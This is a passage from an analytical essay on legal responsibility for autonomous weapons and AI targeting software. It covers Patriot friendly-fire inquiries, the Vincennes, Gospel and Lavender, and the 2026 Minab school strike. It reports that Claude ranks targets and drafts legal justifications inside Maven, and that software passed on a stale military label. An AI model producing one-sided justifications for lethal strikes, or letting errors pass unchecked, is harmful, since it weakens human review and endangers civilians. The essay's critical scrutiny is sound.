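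In the Dutch definition that Verdiesen uses, people deploy an autonomous weapon knowing that they cannot stop the attack once they have launched it. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes human-supervised weapons, which operators can override. This supervision works only if someone with the authority to stop the attack is watching. The order must also state what the weapon does if the enemy jams the link to the operator.

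Without a link, the duty to cancel the attack can be met only through the abort conditions. These can cover what the programmers foresaw and the sensors can detect, such as people standing near the truck, but not a ceasefire announced at 15:20.

### A lorry at a petrol station

At 15:12 the munition dives on a lorry carrying drainpipes. It kills the driver and two customers at a petrol station. The inquiry finds that the engineers never tested the profile on lorries loaded with pipes. The intelligence staff counted ten lorries in the box a week before the strike, but a road closure had since raised the number to 200. The weapons reviewers approved the munition only for light traffic, but nobody on the operations floor had read the annex containing that limit.

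The activating officer had an order, a certified weapon and a week-old count of ten lorries. He did not intend to attack a civilian, and from what he knew, the munition had about a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a lorry. He probably did not commit a war crime, though a court might ask why he had not checked the count. If he had seen the traffic and activated the munition anyway, the order would not necessarily protect him. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, an order can excuse a war crime only if the subordinate was legally bound to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

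The approving commander is in a similar position, with more power to ask questions. Suppose he knew about the 200 lorries and the error rate, and so about the 60 per cent chance of hitting one. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and judges at the International Criminal Court have read foresight of a consequence as something close to certainty, which 60 per cent is not. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians, so the same commander could be guilty under its approach. He may still face punishment for negligence under national military law.

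The engineers are harder to prosecute. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is liable only if they meant to facilitate it, and a careless engineer did not. An engineer who knew about the pipes and hid the test results would bear much more responsibility, perhaps under national fraud or manslaughter law.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and activating the munition was such an act, whatever the munition did next. Nobody has to prove what any one person was thinking. There must still be a breach, and a reasonable mistake after all feasible precautions may not be one. The stale count and the unread annex suggest that the precautions were poor. The state may then owe compensation, though in a coalition the officer, the commander and the munition could come from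 three countries, and each government might blame the others.

Each person's fault may be too small for a criminal conviction, even though together the faults killed three people. The same can happen after an ordinary air strike, for example when a coordinate was wrong and an analyst was tired. An autonomous weapon makes it more likely because engineers and reviewers also contribute to the result, and the crew member who might have noticed the drainpipes is no longer there.

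### Why command responsibility fits poorly

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes that forces under his effective control commit because he failed to control them properly. This applies only if he knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

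The doctrine of command responsibility requires an underlying crime by somebody else, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intentions. The commander also cannot discipline a munition or hand it over to a prosecutor. Treating it as a subordinate would help prosecutors, because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But judges could not simply stretch the doctrine to cover machines, since the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

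Command responsibility still applies to the people around the weapon. If an operator keeps launching munitions over crowded roads, knowing what will happen, and his commander ignores it, the operator is the subordinate and the commander can be held responsible under the doctrine as usual.

For the lorry at the petrol station, the usual reply is that the doctrine is unnecessary because the person who authorised the launch is directly responsible for it. Similarly, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building answers for throwing it, and the question of supervision doesn't arise. Wood agrees, writing that everything the weapon brings about is still the doing of the people whose will it extends. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reach a related conclusion from a more critical position. They want human control to work as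 an "accountability attractor", ensuring that somebody always meets the legal conditions for responsibility.

The reply is partly convincing. The munition cannot be guilty of anything, so its part in choosing the lorry is no defence for the officer who launched it. But an officer can be responsible for an attack without being guilty of a crime, and one who relied on the count of ten lorries may have acted reasonably. A force could narrow this gap by requiring the approving commander to sign for the error rate, the latest traffic count and the reviewers' conditions along with the order. He could not then claim ignorance of them, and he would have a reason to refuse the launch if any of the three was missing.

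## What have automated weapons in service shown?

Armed forces have used automated weapons for more than forty years, mostly against missiles and aircraft. When crews shot down the wrong aircraft, official inquiries reconstructed, sometimes to the second, what the computers had recorded and how people had responded.

### Phalanx and Patriot in automatic operation

Phalanx is a radar-guided ship's gun, used as a last defence against missiles that have got past the ship's other weapons. According to Sari, it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them and assesses whether it has destroyed them, with no operator input during the engagement. The crew and the engineers decide beforehand which speeds and courses count as a threat. The crew also chooses when to put the gun into automatic operation, after which they can only stop it.

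They have little time to do so. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first detects it 15 kilometres away. It will reach the ship in 50 seconds. If the gun can hit it only in the last two kilometres, the gun has under seven seconds to fire, or just over two if the missile is three times as fast.

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army has used since the early 1980s. Its computer tracks objects on radar and classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator has to approve each launch, or in automatic mode, where it launches unless an operator intervenes. Under the Pentagon's definition, it is an autonomous weapon only in automatic mode.

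| | Phalanx, automatic | Patriot, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| What people settle beforehand | When to switch the gun to automatic; which speeds and courses count as a threat | Where the battery stands; classification criteria; rules of engagement; which identification codes to load |
| What the machine does | Searches, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result | Tracks, classifies, selects and launches |
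| What people can still do | Stop it, within seconds | Stop it, within perhaps a minute |

### Why an incoming missile is an easier target

Many of the questions that nobody had answered when the officer activated the munition over the valley hardly arise for a ship under missile attack. An anti-ship missile is a military objective wherever it is, with nobody on board. The ship's radar measures the missile's speed and its course towards the ship, which are close to what makes it dangerous, much as the Harpy detects a radar by its emissions. Destroying the missile saves the ship, and that advantage will still exist when the gun fires. On the open sea, there is usually nobody nearby for stray rounds or debris to hit. The crew could die if they waited for a better weapon or a second opinion.

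A commander can therefore make nearly all the legal judgements before activation, because a closer look at each missile would rarely change them. This is a good defence of the shortened process, but it holds only if the object is a missile. If it is an aircraft with people aboard, most of those judgements change, and the weapon's crew have no more time to decide. Patriot also fires from land, often under airspace that friendly aircraft are using.

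### The Tornado over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

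The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of which were in place before the Tornado appeared on the screen. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met the criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The procedures for returning aircraft took no account of where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach.

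The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft were using. Patriot could still send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

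The board also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile, so the phrase does not mean that Patriot chose and attacked the Tornado without a human.

Identification failed, mostly because of earlier decisions. The crew did check the computer's classification, but they had almost nothing to check it against. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting might have killed them if the target had really been a missile.

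US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the Tornado's IFF failure. According to the Pentagon's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found them not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The British finding is more useful because the next crew would have followed the same rules.

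### The F/A-18 near Karbala

Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of its investigation. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. According to the summary, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

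Identification failed again, and an extra check made things worse. If two batteries each mistake a jet for a missile once in a thousand times, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million times. But if both use software that misreads the flight path in the same way, the second report adds almost nothing. The summary does not explain why the operators were wrong, so a shared software fault is only an inference.

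Hawley (2007), who led a study of the Patriot incidents for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the crews' errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, he writes that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and warnings about it had not reached the crews' training or procedures. He quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

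### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counts eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

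Both judgements are fair. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The error rate per detection was lower still, because some 60 batteries may have detected aircraft millions of times. But friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and even a tiny error rate produced two mistakes. Patriot had the same difficulty as the munition searching for one launcher among 200 lorries.

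According to the board, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. That protocol was a poor choice for a war with nine missiles and many friendly aircraft in the air.

The board recommended more operator control, better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley also wanted soldiers to make the final decision to fire, with better training and a clearer role in relation to the software. According to the official accounts, though, people took part in the decision to fire on both aircraft. Another approval would have helped only if the person giving it had information the computer lacked, or had been more willing to doubt the computer. When there is only a minute to decide, a safe corridor is more dependable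 because planners can set it up in advance.

### USS Vincennes had people in control

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship had Aegis, an advanced radar and computer system, but the captain decided to fire and a sailor pressed the button that authorised the launch. People nonetheless sometimes cite the case as an early warning about automated weapons.

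The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) puts the time from first detection to impact at about seven minutes. The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard to keep its one working gun pointed at them. The captain first learned that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

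One operator reported a military IFF code and identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. He had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment pointed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner moved away. Another sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the Aegis recordings show that it was climbing the whole time and was above 12,000 feet. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed on the report of a descent without checking his display. A Navy medical team suggested that the sailor had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

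Identification failed here too, although Aegis had collected accurate data. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another.

Several people could have corrected the error. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because its course would take it past his own ship. The Vincennes's crew told the task force commander that they intended to fire, and he agreed after asking them to warn the aircraft first. But he had no usable live data link, so he approved the attack based on the crew's mistaken report.

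The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and he censured the air-defence officer for not checking it. Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Crowe also held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. That finding deserves more caution than the ship's recordings, because the American military was investigating itself and could not examine the aircraft's flight recorders.

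Whether a computer would have spared the airliner depends on the rule people had given it. If the rule had been to fire on any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within twenty miles, the computer would have fired sooner than the captain did. A rule to spare climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code would have saved Flight 655, but an attacker could have exploited it.

The case does show that speed and autonomy are separate problems. The crew of the Vincennes had very little time, but their decision involved no autonomous weapon. The munition over the valley can search for ninety minutes without a person checking anything.

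The Navy made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The downed jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's control room and did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. They should have been able to tell from other data that the jets were friendly. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means that people did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

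An officer needs the presence of mind to cancel an attack as well as the means to do it, and in this case the force was also slow to stop. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The investigators found that the battle watch captain, one of the officers supervising the action, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

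### What drones in Ukraine do without a human

Reports of "AI drones" in Ukraine often mix up two things. In one, the pilot chooses a target on the video picture, and software then steers the drone onto it. Jamming often cuts the radio link late in the flight, so the software helps the drone reach a target it would otherwise miss. By 2025 both armies had drones of this kind, which count as semi-autonomous weapons.

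With this kind of guidance, the pilot still chooses the target but may lose the ability to cancel the strike. A pilot who has lost the link cannot call the drone off if an ambulance stops beside the tank, though the remaining flight is usually short.

The second kind of drone would search an area, recognise something as a military vehicle and attack it without a person choosing the target. Developers have claimed such abilities since at least 2023, and small-scale use in combat is plausible, but the public evidence is weak. Much of it comes from manufacturers and officials, who have reasons to exaggerate. A video of a drone hitting a tank looks the same whether the pilot or the software picked the tank. A camera and a powerful processor found in wreckage suggest what the drone could do, but they don't show which functions the crew had switched on.

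To establish that a drone had selected its own target, an investigator would need the order, the target profile and a log showing that nobody had marked the target. Armies at war rarely release such records. The claims therefore show at most that some drones can select targets, not how often they do so in combat or how often they choose wrongly.

### What air defence cannot tell us about the ground

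The success of Phalanx and Patriot against missiles is little evidence that a munition could safely search a town for launchers. Few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile, but many lorries are about the size of a launcher. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft even though such aircraft carry IFF and follow planned routes. A lorry carrying drainpipes has no IFF, and the force using the munition does not know its route.

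The air-defence cases also barely test proportionality. When Phalanx fires at a missile over the open sea, there is usually no civilian harm to weigh against saving the ship. Even a perfect record against missiles would therefore not show that a weapon, or the limits its commander had set, could keep civilian harm proportionate to the military advantage. The Patriot and Vincennes inquiries add little evidence, because the crews mistook their targets for attackers and so could not weigh the harm correctly.

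Even the error rates are hard to compare, because some mistakes are more likely to be discovered than others. The two Patriot mistakes were discovered because the victims belonged to the same coalition. Their services noticed they were missing, and British investigators had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and the cooperation of the US Army. If a munition with no radio link kills a lorry driver in enemy territory, the force that launched it may see only a burned-out vehicle in a satellite picture and record it as a destroyed launcher.

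## What happens to human judgement when software speeds up target approval?

In Gaza and in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, armed forces used software mainly to find, rank and describe targets, and officially a person still approved each attack. That person at least knows which building or truck he is approving for attack, unlike the officer who activated the munition over the valley. The value of his approval depends on how long he spends reviewing the target and whether he has any information besides the software's output.

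### The launcher again, with software

Suppose a decision-support system, which only advises, had processed the drone's video in the 42-minute attack on the launcher. The truck pulls up at 14:05. Within two minutes the software has classified it as a probable launcher, matched the radar signal, measured the coordinates, checked the no-strike list and found the jet with the small missile. An officer then gets a file with a recommended weapon, a direction of attack and a collateral damage estimate.

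The commander could approve the attack at 14:08, but the jet needs 25 minutes to arrive. Because the software has saved time, he could instead send the jet and, before deciding whether to attack, use those minutes to watch the yard, ask about the caretaker's house and check whether the intelligence staff want the launcher left alone.

His understanding of the brickworks now comes largely from the software. If the house is missing from its map, the estimate will show nobody at risk, and he will learn about the family only if he looks at the video himself.

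*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two kinds of system.

| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Only in carrying out the mission | Mainly in target development, execution and assessment |
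| What people decide | General types of target, in advance | Each particular target, after reading the output |
| How a false identification causes harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Only if a person believes it and acts on it |
| Legal assessment | Before activation, so it may be out of date when the weapon strikes | At the time of the decision, but it may lean too heavily on the output |
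| Main safeguards | Limits on target, area and duration; a way to stop the weapon | Users who can question, correct or ignore the output |

The right-hand column assumes that the user questions the output. Blanchard and Bruun see two threats to that. One is speed, because more attacks can take place before anyone gets better information. The other is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own reasoning. At worst, they write, the operator passively approves whatever the system recommends, and the force is in effect using it as an autonomous weapon. The lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, whom they cite, warned in 2024 that the "need" for speed in these systems could harm civilians.

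Even then, the two cases differ slightly. There was no file on the lorry when the munition over the valley hit it. A recommended target, however, has coordinates and a file before the attack, so a second officer could check it and investigators can later find out who read what.

### Gospel and Lavender

Blanchard and Bruun illustrate the danger with Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a system Israel has used in Gaza. It reportedly uses pooled intelligence to recommend targets. A person formally authorises each strike, but the process is set up to move quickly from recommendation to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system had produced 100 in a day.

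The accounts of Lavender, a system that rates people, are more alarming and more disputed. The journalist Yuval Abraham based his April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. According to this account, officers early in the war spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. A companion system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly used phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reached a particular place.

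At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking each person's sex would remove the women among them but not the men.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal conditions for an attack.

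The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing what its rules require, while the officers were describing what they say they did under pressure. The 20-second figure comes from a few anonymous people's testimony about one period of the war, so it does not show how long reviews took on average. Investigators could settle that with the system's logs, if the logs record the time spent on each name and the share of names that officers rejected.

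### Maven and the thousand targets

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon, is the best-known system of this kind. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets inside Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A legal adviser can therefore start from a finished argument for the attack, which probably makes the strike harder to question than if the adviser started from scratch.

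The Maven Smart System is no longer a specialist's tool. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026).

In 2024, before the Iran war, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, had roughly matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. The corps did this in exercises, where it was not under fire and targeting errors killed no one.

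Nearly every account of the Iran war cites 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but the accounts differ on whether these were targets hit or targets suggested by software. Military Times credits the Washington Post with the figure of more than 1,000 targets hit, and says that Maven generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in that time. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two figures don't confirm each other, because a force can hit targets that no software suggested and leave suggested targets alone.

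Later counts are higher. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal figure of over 3,000 targets hit in the first days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 after a month but doesn't name a source.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "advanced AI tools" and said people still made the final decision on what to attack and when. Public evidence shows heavy use of the software and an official policy of human approval, but not how many of the targets began as software recommendations.

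### How long did each decision take?

War on the Rocks puts the time available for each targeting decision at about 86 seconds, which is the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 1,000.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to one team that receives 1,000 unknown targets at midnight and handles them one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel could spend 14.4 minutes on each target, or a hundred reviewers could spend 2.4 hours on each, and still approve 1,000 a day.

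The work may also have started earlier. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, says staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets "in a matter of days". The table uses five days as an example.

| 1,000 targets | One team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed in 24 hours | 86 seconds each | 14.4 minutes each |
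| All assessed over five days | 7.2 minutes each | 72 minutes each |

Many targets in an opening assault are buildings that a force has known about for years. If a board had already validated 800 of the 1,000, one team would have 7.2 minutes for each of the other 200 on the day itself, and the 800 could each have had a week of study long before. A strike rate measures the speed of the last step, so it is weak evidence about the steps before it.

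The number of staff matters more than the number of strikes. Suppose the 2,000 people in the older targeting cell worked in two shifts, with 1,000 on duty at any time, and handled 1,000 targets a day. Each target would get 24 hours of one person's work. If 20 people worked the same shifts and handled the same number of targets, each target would get 14.4 minutes. Much of the older cell's work was presumably copying data from one system to another, and nobody is worse off if a computer does that. But the 14.4 minutes would have to cover all the human work on a target, including checking for signs that the target was a mistake.

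A higher strike rate leads to more mistaken strikes even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in a thousand is a civilian site that every reviewer failed to recognise as one, a force that strikes 50 targets a month will probably hit no such sites that month, while a force that strikes 13,000 should expect to hit 13.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Drop Site News, as relayed by WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT.

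President Trump at first blamed Iran, without evidence. A preliminary US military inquiry then found that American forces were responsible. By late November the Pentagon had not released its full findings, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, a wall went up between it and the base, and Just Security describes the bright paint and playgrounds that followed. The school had its own website. But American records still listed it as a military site, a label that came from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

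An analyst who noticed changes at the site recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, doing the jobs described in NATO's process. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. The reviewers were repeating one another's mistake, much as the second Patriot battery near Karbala repeated the first one's.

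Two checks from outside this group might have helped. One was target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command had used it. The other was the command's team for reducing civilian harm, which had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources, and no member reviewed the site.

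Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted officials to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the prompts for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the sources believed ignoring the prompts contributed directly to the strike.

The attacking side set the deadline at Minab. The school had been in the same place for years and would have been there a week later, but planners had little time because negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation and because they wanted an exceptionally large opening strike. By contrast, the Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute because they believed a missile was about to kill them.

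This bears on the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right on the reported facts, since a recent satellite picture or a search for the school's website would have taken minutes. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would add up to about 167 hours of work, which twenty people could do in a little over eight hours. A United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States bears direct responsibility, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The US government denies this.

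### Was artificial intelligence to blame?

In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school struck in Iran as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. Within days, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that former officials blamed outdated data that people had entered and maintained.

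Later reports are more critical of the software, or at least of how people used it. Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on artificial intelligence contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times. Some personnel apparently expected Maven to detect stale or inconsistent records. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

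These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. The false label was a human error made before Maven was used in this war. Maven may then have passed the label on with a high ranking and a tidy file, and people who thought the software was checking it may have stopped checking it themselves. If Palantir is right that Maven was never meant to spot bad data, the staff's trust in it is more worrying.

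Officials have said that artificial intelligence played a contributing role in the attack on the school, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would let an outsider check this. Nothing in the reporting supports the stronger claim that software decided on its own to attack the school.

Better image recognition would not have helped much at Minab, because there was certainly a building at the coordinates and the mistake was about who used it. Recognition accuracy matters a great deal when the question is whether a truck is a launcher, and Military Times cites Pentagon data that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

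### What experiments show about trusting a machine

Automation bias has a long experimental record, most of it from aviation. In one of the classic studies, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task and gauges that they said were always right. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. These students noticed about 59 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to mention, while those without the aid noticed 97 per cent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

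Training does not reliably stop people from missing problems that automation fails to report. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and her colleagues, 25 professional airline pilots missed about half of such problems.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated task, with advice from either a human analyst or an artificial intelligence. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Maven has more than 100,000 users, and many of them probably know only a little about AI.

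None of these people were targeting staff. Students in a laboratory do not expect an inquiry, and members of the public have not studied the law of armed conflict, so the percentages do not measure how often an officer at Central Command would approve a bad target. But they do make it hard to believe that a person will catch the machine's errors simply because he is allowed to overrule it.

The students' first kind of error is the closest match for Minab. They assumed nothing was wrong because the aid gave no warning, and some of the Maven users apparently did the same. CNN's sources describe almost the reverse, with officials clicking past warnings that the software did give. Both errors can happen in the same office on the same day. People under pressure may accept or dismiss the software's output depending on whether it lets them continue, and in that case automation bias is only part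 of the problem.

### Does faster analysis leave more time for judgement?

Supporters of these systems reasonably argue that a computer can do much of the collecting and comparing of material that takes up analysts' days, and do it faster. Blanchard and Bruun accept that this gives people an opportunity for "higher-order thinking". War on the Rocks adds that the same software could improve oversight, for example by bringing up relevant precedents or presenting the case against each recommended target.

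Whether people get more time to judge each target depends on how many targets the commander wants. Suppose a team spends three hours collecting material on a target and one hour judging it, and so handles six targets a day. Software then cuts the collecting to 15 minutes.

| Targets a day | Collecting, per target | Judging, per target |
|---|---|---|
| 6, without software | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 6, with software | 15 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |
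| 24, with software | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 96, with software | 15 minutes | None |

The supporters are right at six targets a day, when the team has nearly four times as long to think as it did before it got the software, but at 24 a day it has less time than before.

In Iran the commanders seem to have used the time saved to pursue more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use such systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". A force normally strikes the most valuable targets first, so later ones offer less military advantage to weigh against the danger to civilians. Staff therefore need to give proportionality more thought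 as a campaign goes on, even if by then they are used to approving targets quickly.

Some of the remedies take little time. Palantir has reportedly added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for anything that would disqualify it. Some targeting experts also want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which might have shown the school in Minab. Once such a check takes a second, a commander can hardly call it infeasible, so the software could raise the standard of care the law requires. The check still has to stop the process until a person has dealt with what it finds, because officials in the Minab case reportedly had warnings and went ahead.

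Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He worries less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

A force could also test its reviewers beforehand. Airport security services project fake images of weapons onto their X-ray screens to check whether staff are paying attention. A headquarters could do the same in an exercise by adding a few schools and clinics, falsely labelled as military sites, to a list of 1,000 targets. If the reviewers approve them, the commander knows he needs more people, fewer targets or a later start.

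## What do current doctrine, policy and treaty talks require?

In April 2026, weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the American counterpart of AJP-3.9. The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore depend on Bloomberg's account of the text, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* and, at greater length, by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

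### Software that "initiates actions"

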